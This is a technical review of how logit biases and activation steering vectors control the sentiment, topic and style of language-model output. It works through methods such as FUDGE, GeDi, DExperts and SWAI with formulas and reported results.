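# Steerability of language models: how far logit and activation interventions can control generated text

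## How a language model chooses words, and what steering changes

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. To write, it computes those probabilities, picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Steering means changing that computation while it runs, for example to make the text more cheerful or formal, or to change its subject. It leaves the weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training, unchanged. The two main targets are the logits, which are the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and the activations, which are the vectors inside the network from which it computes the logits.

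### From a prompt to the next word

Suppose OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, is given a restaurant review to continue that begins "The food at the new place on Mill Street was". A tokeniser first cuts this prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) lists 100,278 vocabulary entries for the 32-billion-weight model in the same family. This example follows the last token, "was", through the 7-billion-weight model, because the model predicts the next word at that token's position.

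The first step is a lookup. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each vocabulary entry, and the vector for "was" is a list of 4,096 numbers. It then goes through 32 layers (both figures come from *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), which used this model). Each layer has two parts. An attention block brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, which is how "food" comes to bear on whatever follows "was". A feed-forward block then transforms the vector at that one position. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

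$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. By the top of the network the vector is the embedding of "was" plus 64 updates.

This running sum is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but which the layers "read" from and "write" to. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. The paper also reports hints that some components do remove information, by writing the negative of what they read. A vector that an experimenter adds at a middle layer can therefore reach the output just as a layer's own update does, but later layers may alter or remove it along the way.

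Before the vector becomes a prediction, the model normalises it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common methods. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each number. RMSNorm, which models such as Llama 2 use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both methods remove the vector's overall length, so doubling every number in the final residual stream gives the same result (up to a tiny constant that implementations add for stability). The direct effect of an added vector therefore depends on its length relative to the vector it joins, and a steering strength that has a mild effect on one model may ruin another's output.

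Models also normalise inside the layers, but at different points. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), GPT-2 and Pythia, two older open model families, normalise before each block, while OLMo 2 normalises after it.

Last comes the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which again has one vector per vocabulary entry. The logit of a token is the dot product of its entry with the normalised residual stream, so 4,096 numbers go in and about 100,000 logits come out. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole last stage in one line:

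$$p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_L)\big)$$

with LN for the normalisation and $L$ for the last layer. Nothing stops a researcher from applying the unembedding matrix earlier, to the vector after layer 10 or 20, and looking at which token would win. The name for this trick is the logit lens. In an example from Northeastern University, the top candidate after "Miles Davis plays the" goes from "thing" to "jazz" to "horn" and ends at "trumpet". The prediction forms gradually, and that leaves room to intervene before it has settled.

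Softmax turns the logits $u$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example of converting logits to probabilities for the prefix "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary cut down to four words. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding ten to all four would leave them unchanged. The difference of 0.3 between "all" and "the" makes "all" about 1.35 times as probable as "the", whatever the other words' logits are.

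Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which tends to make the text generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many of them that sampling picks one often enough to produce weird sentences. A common remedy is to divide all logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At 10, the four words are almost equally probable.

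Temperature changes the logits, but it doesn't count as steering here because it keeps the candidates in the same order and favours no particular kind of text. It does affect what a steering experiment can detect. Under greedy decoding, a push towards cheerful words changes the output at a given step only if one of them overtakes the most probable candidate. Sampling can also hide an effect. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that words tied to a concept may become more probable but still be too rare to show up in sampled text.

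The model then adds the new token to the prompt and repeats the process. If a small push makes the review continue with "delicious" instead of "cold", every later prediction is based on text that includes "delicious", and much of the remaining sentence may fit that word without further pushing.

### Where the interventions go

Logit steering acts between the unembedding matrix and the softmax, for instance by raising the scores of favoured words. Activation steering acts further down, most often on the residual stream at a chosen layer $\ell$:

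$$h^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector, which researchers usually compute from the model's activations on example texts, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength.

The two differ in how much of the network still has to run after the change. A change to the logits has an exact and immediate effect on the probabilities of that step. A vector added after layer 16 of 32 passes through 16 more layers, all of which now compute their updates from an altered stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the resulting logits as

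$$y(\alpha) = \text{LN}\big(h^{(\ell)} + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)\,W_U^\top$$

The term $\alpha v$ stays in the stream to the end, and $R(\alpha)$ is everything the later layers add, which itself depends on $\alpha$. One has to run the model to find $R(\alpha)$, because the steering vector alone doesn't determine it. This is the basic reason activation steering is harder to predict. It also makes the method attractive, because the later layers work out which words make a text joyful or formal, and the experimenter doesn't have to list them.

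Prompting and fine-tuning are the obvious alternatives. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit from IBM Research, groups all such methods by whether they act on the prompt, the weights or architecture, the internal states during a run, or the decoding of the output. Activation steering acts on the internal states, and logit steering acts on the decoding.

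Anyone who can type can use a prompt. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* that activation steering requires reading and changing a model's internals during the run, which most users of a commercial service cannot do. For example, the table in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* lists vectors of 8,192 numbers for Llama 3 70B and 5,120 for Qwen3-32B, both open models, but lists the size for the closed GPT-4 as "unknown". Logit steering requires less access, since a provider could let users adjust next-token scores without releasing any weights. But users still need a way to change the scores before the model draws the token, and many methods also require reading them. The experiments therefore use open models almost entirely.

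### Base and instruction-tuned models

Open models often come in two versions. A base model has only been pretrained, meaning that its developers adjusted its weights to make each actual next token in a very large body of text more probable. An instruction-tuned model starts from those weights and is trained further on requests paired with good responses. This is often followed by preference training, which uses people's judgments of which of two candidate answers is better. OLMo 2 comes in both versions at 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion weights, which makes it useful for studying how the extra training affects steering.

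A base model given "The food at the new place on Mill Street was" will continue the review. An instruction-tuned model normally receives its input inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's message from the reply, and it may answer the fragment with a question about what the user wants. To compare the two fairly, researchers must therefore decide whether to give both models the same text or give each the format it was trained on.

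### Cross-entropy and perplexity

The quantity that pretraining pushes down is cross-entropy, the average negative log probability of the tokens in a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{H}$$

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logs are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 1.386. Their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is $e^{1.04}$, or about 2.83. Multiplying the probabilities to get 1/64 and taking the fourth root of 64 gives the same answer. Loosely, the model was as uncertain at each step as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. One surprising token can raise perplexity sharply. If the second 0.5 were 0.001, perplexity would be 13.4.

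Steering studies use these measures in two ways. Some have a separate model score the text that the steered model writes. High perplexity then means that the scorer assigns the text low probability, but low perplexity doesn't guarantee that the text is good. Other studies run the steered model over ordinary human text and record how much worse its predictions have become, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues do on a million tokens of web text. This second method measures damage to the model rather than the quality of its output, so you can't infer much about one from the other. Jurafsky and Martin also note that perplexity is an average per token, so it isn't directly comparable between models that split the same text into different tokens.

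### What there is to steer

Sentiment is whether a text is positive or negative about its subject. The Mill Street review can continue with "excellent, and we'll be back" or "cold, and we won't". Topic is what the text is about. "Cooked over oak charcoal, which burns hotter than gas" moves the review towards cooking technique, while "cheap, since rents on the street have halved" moves it towards economics. Style is how the text is worded. "Of a consistently high standard" and "so, so good, honestly" make the same judgement of the food, the first formally and the second informally.

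These categories overlap. The twelve target concepts of Taimeskhanov and colleagues mix topics (maths, coding, medicine) with character traits such as joy and impoliteness, and joy is largely a matter of sentiment. Style is the easiest of the three to measure, at least in part. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas to score texts on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The paper tests prompting, selection of the best of many sampled answers, and fine-tuning, not logit or activation steering, but one result is relevant to any method. When asked to make texts harder to read, with no instruction about formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made them more formal. Changing one property can change another, so a study that measures only its target will miss these side effects.

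In this report, "steerability" means how far a model's output moves towards a chosen property when someone intervenes on the logits or activations. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the word this way for activations. Chang and colleagues, among others, use it for how well a model follows goals stated in a prompt.

Moving the output towards a target concept isn't enough for steering to succeed. A model that answers every prompt with "delicious delicious delicious" has moved a long way towards positive sentiment. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) therefore requires both that the target concept show in the text and that the model stay fluent and keep following instructions. Steering can damage these abilities. Miehling and colleagues demonstrated their toolkit on a small Qwen model with a related method, which rescales attention towards the instructions in a prompt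 so that the model follows them better. When they increased the strength past a certain point, the responses got worse and the model followed the instructions less well.

A method that works in one case does not reliably work in the next. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes how later tests dampened early optimism about steering vectors, and how earlier analyses suggested that success often depends more on the data used to build the vector than on the model. The open questions are how much control these interventions give over sentiment, topic and style, on which models, and how much they reduce the quality of the text.

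## Steering by changing the logits

The simplest logit intervention adds a constant, delta, to the logits of chosen words at every step. Suppose that at some point in the Mill Street review only three words are possible, with logits of 1 for "good", 2 for "bad" and 3 for "the". The softmax gives them probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Adding 1.5 to the logit of "good" raises its probability to 0.31 and lowers those of "bad" and "the" to 0.19 and 0.51.

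Adding $\delta$ to a logit multiplies the word's odds (its probability divided by that of everything else) by $e^\delta$, which is about 4.5 for $\delta = 1.5$. The effect on the probability depends on its starting value. Adding 1.5 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.82, but raises 0.001 to only 0.0045. Under greedy decoding, the output in the example above wouldn't change, since 2.5 is still less than 3.

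### The smallest change for a given effect

There is a good argument for adding something to the logits and not, say, rewriting the probabilities by hand. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution $q$ has moved from a distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Give each word $i$ a score $s_i$ for how well it fits the target, and look for the distribution closest to the model's own $p$ among all those with an average score of $c$. The answer is

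$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\lambda s_i}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one and $\lambda$ is whatever number brings the average to $c$. In terms of logits, this means adding $\lambda s_i$ to each. The proof takes two lines. From the formula, $\ln(q_i/p_i)=\lambda s_i-\ln Z$. So for any rival $r$ with the same average score,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)+\lambda c-\ln Z=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

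and since a KL divergence is never negative, no rival is closer to $p$ than $q$ is.

A fixed bias is the case where favoured words score 1 and all others score 0, so the average score is the total probability of the favoured words. In the example, raising the probability of "good" to 0.31 with a bias gives a KL divergence of 0.188. Taking all of the extra probability from "the" and leaving "bad" unchanged would give 0.200.

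But this change is the smallest only at one step and for one choice of scores, and it does not guarantee good text. Yang and Klein (2021) used a fixed bias as a baseline for topic control in *FUDGE*. They gave GPT-2 Medium lists of words for seven topics, such as space and politics, added a constant to the logit of every listed word, and generated 420 texts of 80 tokens. Their success score counted related words that were not on the list, so that repeating the list would not count as success. The biased model scored 0.14 and the unsteered model 0.22. The biased model often repeated the listed words, even though they had tuned the size of the bias. Human raters found 49% of the biased texts on topic but gave them 2.5 out of 5 for fluency, while unsteered texts got 4.1 in a separate comparison. Perplexity did not reflect this loss of fluency, since it was better for the biased texts (33.8)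 than for the unsteered ones (37.1). A later section discusses this problem with perplexity.

### From one step to a whole text

Part of the problem is that a word's score doesn't reflect what the word leads to. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses an example from research on forcing models to obey a grammar. A model writes five binary digits at random, so all 32 strings are equally likely. The grammar allows only 17 of them, 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Restricting the model's own distribution to valid strings should therefore give each one a probability of 1/17.

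Suppose a model generates five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the only valid strings are 00000 and those that start with 1. The usual method gives a logit of minus infinity to any digit that would make a valid ending impossible. It allows 0 as the first digit because 00000 is still reachable. The model therefore starts with 0 half the time and must then add four more zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2, although it should be as likely as each of the other 16 valid strings. The correction is to multiply each digit's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would go on to complete a valid string. For the first digit, that chance is 1 after a 1 and 1/16 after a 0, so multiplying each by 1/2 and rescaling gives probabilities of 16/17 and 1/17.

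The same rule holds for any attribute $a$ of the finished text, such as being positive:

$$p(\text{token}\mid\text{context},a)\;\propto\;p(\text{token}\mid\text{context})\;p(a\mid\text{context},\text{token})$$

The last factor is the probability that the text will end up with the attribute if the model adds this token and then continues without steering. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that conditioning exactly on a grammar requires this probability for each candidate token. For less strictly defined attributes, *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls it the expected attribute probability. It is the sum, over every possible continuation, of the continuation's probability times the probability that a classifier accepts the whole text.

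Suppose the Mill Street review can continue with "expensive" or "cold", each with probability 0.5. A list of negative words might well contain both. But if 40% of the continuations after "expensive" are positive ("but worth every penny") and only 5% of those after "cold" are, the correct probabilities given a positive continuation are 0.89 for "expensive" and 0.11 for "cold".

The KL argument also applies to whole texts. Among distributions over texts with a given average score $S$, the one closest to the model's multiplies the probability of each text by $e^{\lambda S}$. The factor for the next token is then the average of $e^{\lambda S}$ over all continuations. Even if $S$ is just the sum of the token scores, this factor has two parts, one for the token's own score and one for the scores of the tokens it makes likely later. A fixed bias includes only the first part, so it gives the same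 distribution only if the second part is equal for every candidate token.

Computing the factor exactly is infeasible for a real model, because a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens allows about $10^{100}$ continuations of 20 tokens. The methods that follow differ mainly in whether they estimate the factor and, if so, how.

### Predicting how the text will turn out

FUDGE, Yang and Klein's method, uses the formula above directly and trains a small classifier to estimate the last factor. They train the classifier on texts labeled for the attribute, teaching it to predict each complete text's label from every prefix of that text. During generation, the classifier scores the model's 200 most probable next tokens, and FUDGE adds the logarithm of each score to that token's log probability.

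On the topic task, FUDGE's success score was 0.59, with a perplexity of 40.7. PPLM, an early method that edits activations using a classifier's gradients, scored 0.48. Human raters judged 78% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of the unsteered ones, and rated FUDGE's texts slightly more fluent. One of FUDGE's texts on space begins with a "mysterious ship". Neither word was on the topic's word list, but the phrase can lead to a mention of "Earth", which was on the list.

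Yang and Klein also tested FUDGE on a constraint that no list of words could express, completing couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a line that rhymes, scans and ends a sentence. Unsteered GPT-2 Medium and PPLM never produced such a line. FUDGE did so 44% of the time, though perplexity rose from 44.3 to 70.9. The effect on style was smaller. When FUDGE steered a Spanish-English translation model towards formal English, the average formality score rose from 0.41 to 0.48, with no loss in translation quality.

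In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) proved a result about this approximation for a close relative of FUDGE that predicts a numerical reward for the finished text. If its training texts come from the model being steered, then under regularity conditions training finds a stationary point of the right objective, which is to predict the expected reward when that model continues unsteered. With $V$ as this expected reward, the best distribution for a single step is proportional to the base probability times $e^{\lambda V}$, so the score in the KL argument already accounts for the text still to come. Yang and Klein met the condition on training texts for topics and couplets, where they trained on ten million GPT-2 samples, but not for formality, where their classifier learned from text written by people.

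FUDGE's classifier has to read every candidate token separately. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoid this by using a small language model as the classifier. They train it on texts that carry a label at the front, so that it can predict the next token under the wanted class $c$ or the unwanted class $\bar c$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text so far belongs to $c$:

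$$p(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{p(c)\prod_{j\le t}p(x_j\mid x_{<j},c)}{\sum_{c'\in\{c,\bar c\}}p(c')\prod_{j\le t}p(x_j\mid x_{<j},c')}$$

$$p_{\text{steered}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;\propto\;p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;p(c\mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

An exponent $\omega$ above 1 strengthens the steering. Two runs of the small model, one for each label, score all candidates at once. Krause and colleagues also adjust the likelihoods for text length and remove candidates with a low class probability. Because the labels apply to complete texts, the class probability is in principle the same quantity that FUDGE estimates, but for the texts in the training set rather than those the large model would write.

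The guide model had 345 million weights and learned sentiment from film reviews. When it wrote the continuation of a book chapter itself, raters said that more than half of its continuations resembled film reviews. When it only guided the larger GPT-2 XL towards positive text, 2% did, because words common to positive and negative reviews cancel in the ratio of the guide's probabilities for the two. On a five-point scale of positivity, GPT-2 XL's continuations scored 3.2 unsteered, 3.7 when steered up and 2.0 when steered down, and they still read like books. With a guide trained on news topics, relevance to business rose from 1.95 to 4.41 out of 5, while linguistic quality fell from 3.44 to 3.21 out of 4. For sports, science and world news, quality fell by only 0.05.

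### Experts and anti-experts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, skip the classification and add the difference between two models' logits:

$$p_{\text{steered}}=\text{softmax}\big(z+\alpha\,(z^{+}-z^{-})\big)$$

Here $z$ comes from the base model, $z^+$ from an expert fine-tuned on text with the attribute, and $z^-$ from an anti-expert fine-tuned on text with the opposite attribute. Equivalently, the method multiplies each token's probability by $(p^+/p^-)^\alpha$.

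By Bayes' rule, the ratio $p^+/p^-$ for a token is proportional to the odds, as estimated by the two experts, that the text is positive once the token is added. DExperts uses these odds, whereas FUDGE uses the probability that the text is positive. When the text is already clearly positive, FUDGE's factor is close to 1 for every candidate token, so it has little effect. Odds have no upper limit, so DExperts continues to favour positive words.

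In the sentiment experiment, Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, with experts they had fine-tuned on about 4,000 film reviews for each sentiment. They collected prompts from web text and sorted them by how unsteered GPT-2 continued them. Neutral prompts led to positive continuations about half the time, and negative prompts never did. The steered model generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, with $\alpha$ at 3.2. The table gives the share of continuations that a classifier labeled positive and their perplexity under the larger GPT-2 XL.

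| Method, steering towards positive | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.3 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 8.7% | 142.1 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 26.8% | 58.4 |
| Positive expert writing alone | 79.8% | 43.8% | 64.3 |
| DExperts, small experts | 94.6% | 31.6% | 42.1 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 36.4% | 45.8 |

Steering toward negative sentiment left 3.8% of continuations positive on neutral prompts and 36.0% on positive ones, at a perplexity of 45.9. So by 2021, steering could almost always set the sentiment of a short continuation when the prompt was neutral, but it produced a positive continuation from a negative prompt only about a third of the time. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the classifier had learned from the same film reviews as the experts. Human raters agreed on the direction, preferring DExperts'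 sentiment to that of the base model, PPLM and two other methods in 62 to 78% of comparisons on positive prompts with a negative target.

Pushing away from negative text without the positive expert worked poorly. Only 60.7% of outputs were positive on neutral prompts and 4.4% on negative ones, so moving away from one sentiment evidently doesn't take a text far towards the other.

The two experts needn't be separately trained. *PREADD* (2023) runs one model with and without an instruction in front of the text, takes the difference in log probabilities and multiplies it. A multiplier of 1 is ordinary prompting, larger ones exaggerate the instruction, and negative ones steer away from it, which is useful because telling a model what not to write often fails. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, generalise the idea to formulas,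 such as twice the log probabilities of a model prompted to write formally minus those of the same model without the prompt. They prove that adding weighted log probabilities yields the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from the models in the formula. DExperts and FUDGE both fit their notation.

### Word counts in place of trained models

All of this requires a second model, or at least a second run of the first one. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, go back to something close to a fixed bias, but use statistics to choose the words. Their method, SWAI, begins with a set of texts sorted into classes, such as news articles at elementary, intermediate and advanced reading levels. For each token $v$ and target class $r$ they compute a log-odds score:

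$$s_r(v)=\ln\frac{n}{T-n}-\ln\frac{n'}{T'-n'}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the token occurs in the target class, $T$ is the sum of these counts over the vocabulary, and $n'$ and $T'$ are the same quantities for all other classes combined. Every count includes an extra 1% of the token's total across all classes to prevent division by zero and logarithms of zero.

Rare words make this score unreliable, so the next step divides it by its estimated standard error:

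$$z_r(v)=\frac{s_r(v)}{\sqrt{1/n+1/n'}}$$

If a target class has 100,000 tokens and the other text has 200,000, a word that occurs 120 times in the target and 60 times elsewhere has a log-odds score of about 1.4. A word that occurs twice in the target and once elsewhere has the same score. After normalisation, the common word scores about 8.7 and the rare one 1.1. In the real tables, the top tokens for elementary English are "people" (13.7) and the full stop (12.9). For advanced English they are "being", "as" and "by", and for politeness "Thanks".

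During generation, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable next tokens, ranks them by $z_r$, and adds 1.5 to the logits of the top half. All 50 get the same increase, whether their score is 13.7 or barely above zero. By the KL argument, this raises the favoured group's total probability with the least KL divergence, but a different adjustment could raise the average score by the same amount with less divergence. Because SWAI always favours half the tokens, it also raises some that don't have positive scores. Of the favoured tokens, 80 to 85% had positive scores on reading level and 63 to 71% on politeness. Nearly all the rest were missing from the tables.

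An and colleagues tested the method on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B. The models rewrote news articles at one of the three reading levels, or rewrote requests from Wikipedia editors to be polite, neutral or impolite. GPT-4o then judged which class each result belonged to. Each cell shows the share of results judged to be in the target class, followed by the perplexity.

| Task and model | Prompting | GeDi | DExperts | SWAI |
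|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, 8B | 37.1% / 12.0 | 39.0% / 11.9 | 35.1% / 13.1 | 84.5% / 8.9 |
| Reading level, 1B | 28.9% / 13.5 | 37.7% / 13.5 | 15.6% / 14.4 | 71.1% / 12.5 |
| Politeness, 8B | 56.7% / 18.6 | 22.1% / 52.0 | 68.8% / 15.6 | 77.2% / 25.9 |
| Politeness, 1B | 49.5% / 38.8 | 15.6% / 64.7 | 71.4% / 21.7 | 79.2% / 31.9 |

On reading level, SWAI has both the best control and the lowest perplexity. The results for politeness are more mixed. On the 8B model, SWAI's perplexity is well above that of prompting. DExperts has lower perplexity than SWAI on both models, and its accuracy comes within about eight points of SWAI's.

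The margins over the other methods are somewhat suspect. Prompting is a weak comparison here because these are base models. DExperts' reading-level results look wrong. On both models, its precision is exactly 33.33%, its recall is a third of its accuracy, and its agreement with the targets is exactly at chance level. That pattern appears when all the scored texts have the same target class, so these figures may cover only one of the three reading levels. The program also allowed longer texts for higher reading levels, so length alone may have helped the judge identify the level.

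The evidence that SWAI has a real effect is stronger. Three human annotators recognised the intended level in 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate ones and 73% of advanced ones. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens and changed nothing else, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. With the table for advanced English, the share of texts that came out elementary as intended fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. The control therefore depends on which tokens get which scores, not just on changing the logits.

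The size of the logit change, delta, also affects accuracy. On reading level with the 8B model, accuracy was 64.7% at a delta of 1.0, rose to 84.5% at 1.5, and fell at 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the fall to words that are typical of the target but don't fit the context, which make the text less coherent and its level harder to recognise. The 84.5% is also the main result in the table, so the best setting of the sweep and the main result rest on the same data.

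There is only one set of results for toxicity, and it doesn't include perplexities or the name of the model. When the target was toxic text, the judge called 38% of SWAI's outputs toxic, compared with 0.5% for prompting. Overall accuracy was 78.3% for SWAI and 76.9% for DExperts. DExperts had the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 0.585 to SWAI's 0.552. These two scores may not be comparable, because SWAI's is the F1 for the toxic class alone, while DExperts' doesn't fit that formula and looks like an average over both classes.

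*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (Ahmed, 2026) tested whether word statistics could steer the style of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. Ahmed counted single words, pairs and triples in *Don Quixote*, news text and scientific abstracts, then added the weighted log probabilities to the model's logits. Only a weight of 0.1 with *Don Quixote* helped, reducing the text's perplexity under the novel's word statistics by 25%. Prompting the model to write in the style of Cervantes reduced it by 77%. With the scientific abstracts, weights of 0.15 or more raised the base model's perplexity above 6,000.

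The formula may explain much of this. Log probabilities are negative, and Ahmed adds them only to tokens that occur in the counts for the current context, leaving the others unchanged. As written, the update therefore lowers the logits of words the style corpus uses relative to words it doesn't. The share of word pairs that also occur in *Don Quixote* accordingly fell from 48% to 14% as the weight rose. This result is a reason to check where a score's zero point lies, but only weak evidence against logit steering of style. SWAI and DExperts avoid the problem by scoring each word against its frequency in contrasting text.

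### What a push on words cannot do

SWAI lacks the lookahead that FUDGE was built to provide. Under hard constraints, this can leave the output invalid even when every step is valid. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that must write JSON, a data format with nested brackets, but keeps opening new brackets until it reaches its length limit. One remedy is sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many versions in parallel, reweights them as they grow, and replaces less promising versions with copies of better ones. With enough versions, the result approaches the correct whole-text distribution, but the model must run for each version. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) adds learned "twist" functions, which at their best supply exactly the missing weight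 for possible continuations.

TRACE, by Weng and colleagues, needs less computation. It keeps a table with one weight per word but pairs it with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler imitation of the language model for which the sum over all continuations can be computed exactly. On GPT-2 Large, TRACE cut a measure of toxicity from 0.385 to 0.187, raised perplexity from 25.6 to 27.5 and took 10% more time. Weng and colleagues list DExperts at 0.314, but that score comes from the original DExperts experiment, in which unsteered GPT-2 scored 0.527, so both methods reduced toxicity by about 0.2. TRACE has a clearer advantage in perplexity, which it raised by about two points, compared with about seven for DExperts.

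Looking ahead doesn't help with properties that individual words don't carry. Weng and colleagues found that their table of word weights was clearly worse at predicting toxicity than neural classifiers that read the whole text. Whether a text is insulting depends partly on how its words combine. Something similar may explain SWAI's trouble with the intermediate reading level. That level's most typical token, "However", scores only 3.0, and human annotators recognised the level least often. Intermediate texts have few distinctive words. They mostly use somewhat harder words than elementary texts and somewhat easier ones than advanced texts, and a list of favoured words is a poor way to specify that.

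Fixed logit biases fail most clearly with negation, because they raise the logit of "good" by the same amount after "the food was" and "the food was not". If "good" has a probability of 0.3 after "not", a bias of 1.5 raises it to 0.66, which makes the review more negative when the aim was to make it more positive. With a bias toward simple words, SWAI generated the sentence "Logging is not good" in one of its elementary texts. The sentence is easy to read, as intended, but the same mechanism would have backfired if the goal had been positive sentiment. FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts are less prone to this problem because their auxiliary models process the "not" before scoring the next word.

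Finally, the wanted word may not be among the candidates. SWAI considers 100 tokens and FUDGE 200. DExperts keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the base model's distribution, and its experts can't restore a token from outside that set. These limits protect fluency, but if the review is about to discuss the price of the food and "charcoal" isn't among the candidates, no bias can introduce it. Removing the limit doesn't help much, because raising a word's probability from 0.00001 to 0.3 takes a bias of about 10.7, and the same bias would make the word almost certain at any step where it already had a probability of 0.01. Dekoninck and colleagues encounter this problem with weighted sums of models, and propose taking the higher of two models' probabilities for each token instead. This allows an unusual word when either model gives it a high enough probability at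 that point in the text, but doesn't help when neither does.

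## Steering by editing activations

Fixed logit biases fail on negation because they ignore the context. Changing the residual stream from $h$ to $h+\alpha v$, where $v$ is a steering vector, can avoid this problem because later layers process the edit together with a "not" in the text. How much the result differs from that of a logit bias depends on how many layers follow the edit.

### The link to logit biases

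Consider a vector added after the last layer, and ignore the normalisation for the moment. The logits become

$$W_U(h+\alpha v)=W_U h+\alpha W_U v$$

The term $\alpha W_U v$ is a fixed logit bias, because it has one number for each vocabulary entry and does not depend on $h$. It changes each token's logit by $\alpha$ times the dot product of $v$ with that token's unembedding vector, whatever the context. If this change is 1.5 for "good", the vector also adds 1.5 to the logit of "good" after "was not", so the negation problem recurs.

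The bias is also less flexible than one written by hand. In OLMo 2 7B, the 4,096 numbers in $v$ determine about 100,000 logit changes. $v$ generally can't raise only the logit of "good", because a vector that overlaps with the one for "good" also overlaps with those of many other words.

Normalisation changes the size of the bias but not its pattern. Write $r$ for the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, $g$ for its learned scales and $u$ for the unsteered logits. The steered logits are then

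$$u'=\frac{r(h)}{r(h+\alpha v)}\,u+\frac{\alpha}{r(h+\alpha v)}\,W_U(g\odot v)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. If the vector makes the stream longer, the first fraction is below 1 and the unsteered logits shrink, which has the same effect as a higher temperature.

For a vector added earlier, after layer $\ell$, there is no such exact formula, but for small $\alpha$

$$u'\approx u+\alpha J_\ell(x)\,v$$

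Here $J_\ell(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the residual stream after layer $\ell$, for the input text $x$. After the last layer, without normalisation, it equals $W_U$. At earlier layers, it also includes the response of every remaining attention and feed-forward block, which depends on the text.

If $v$ moves the stream towards positive sentiment, the later layers can raise the probability of "good" after "was" and of "bad" after "was not". They can also make probable a word that ranked far below the top 200 candidates before the edit. But the effect is harder to predict, because it differs from text to text and the approximation becomes inaccurate when $\alpha$ is large.

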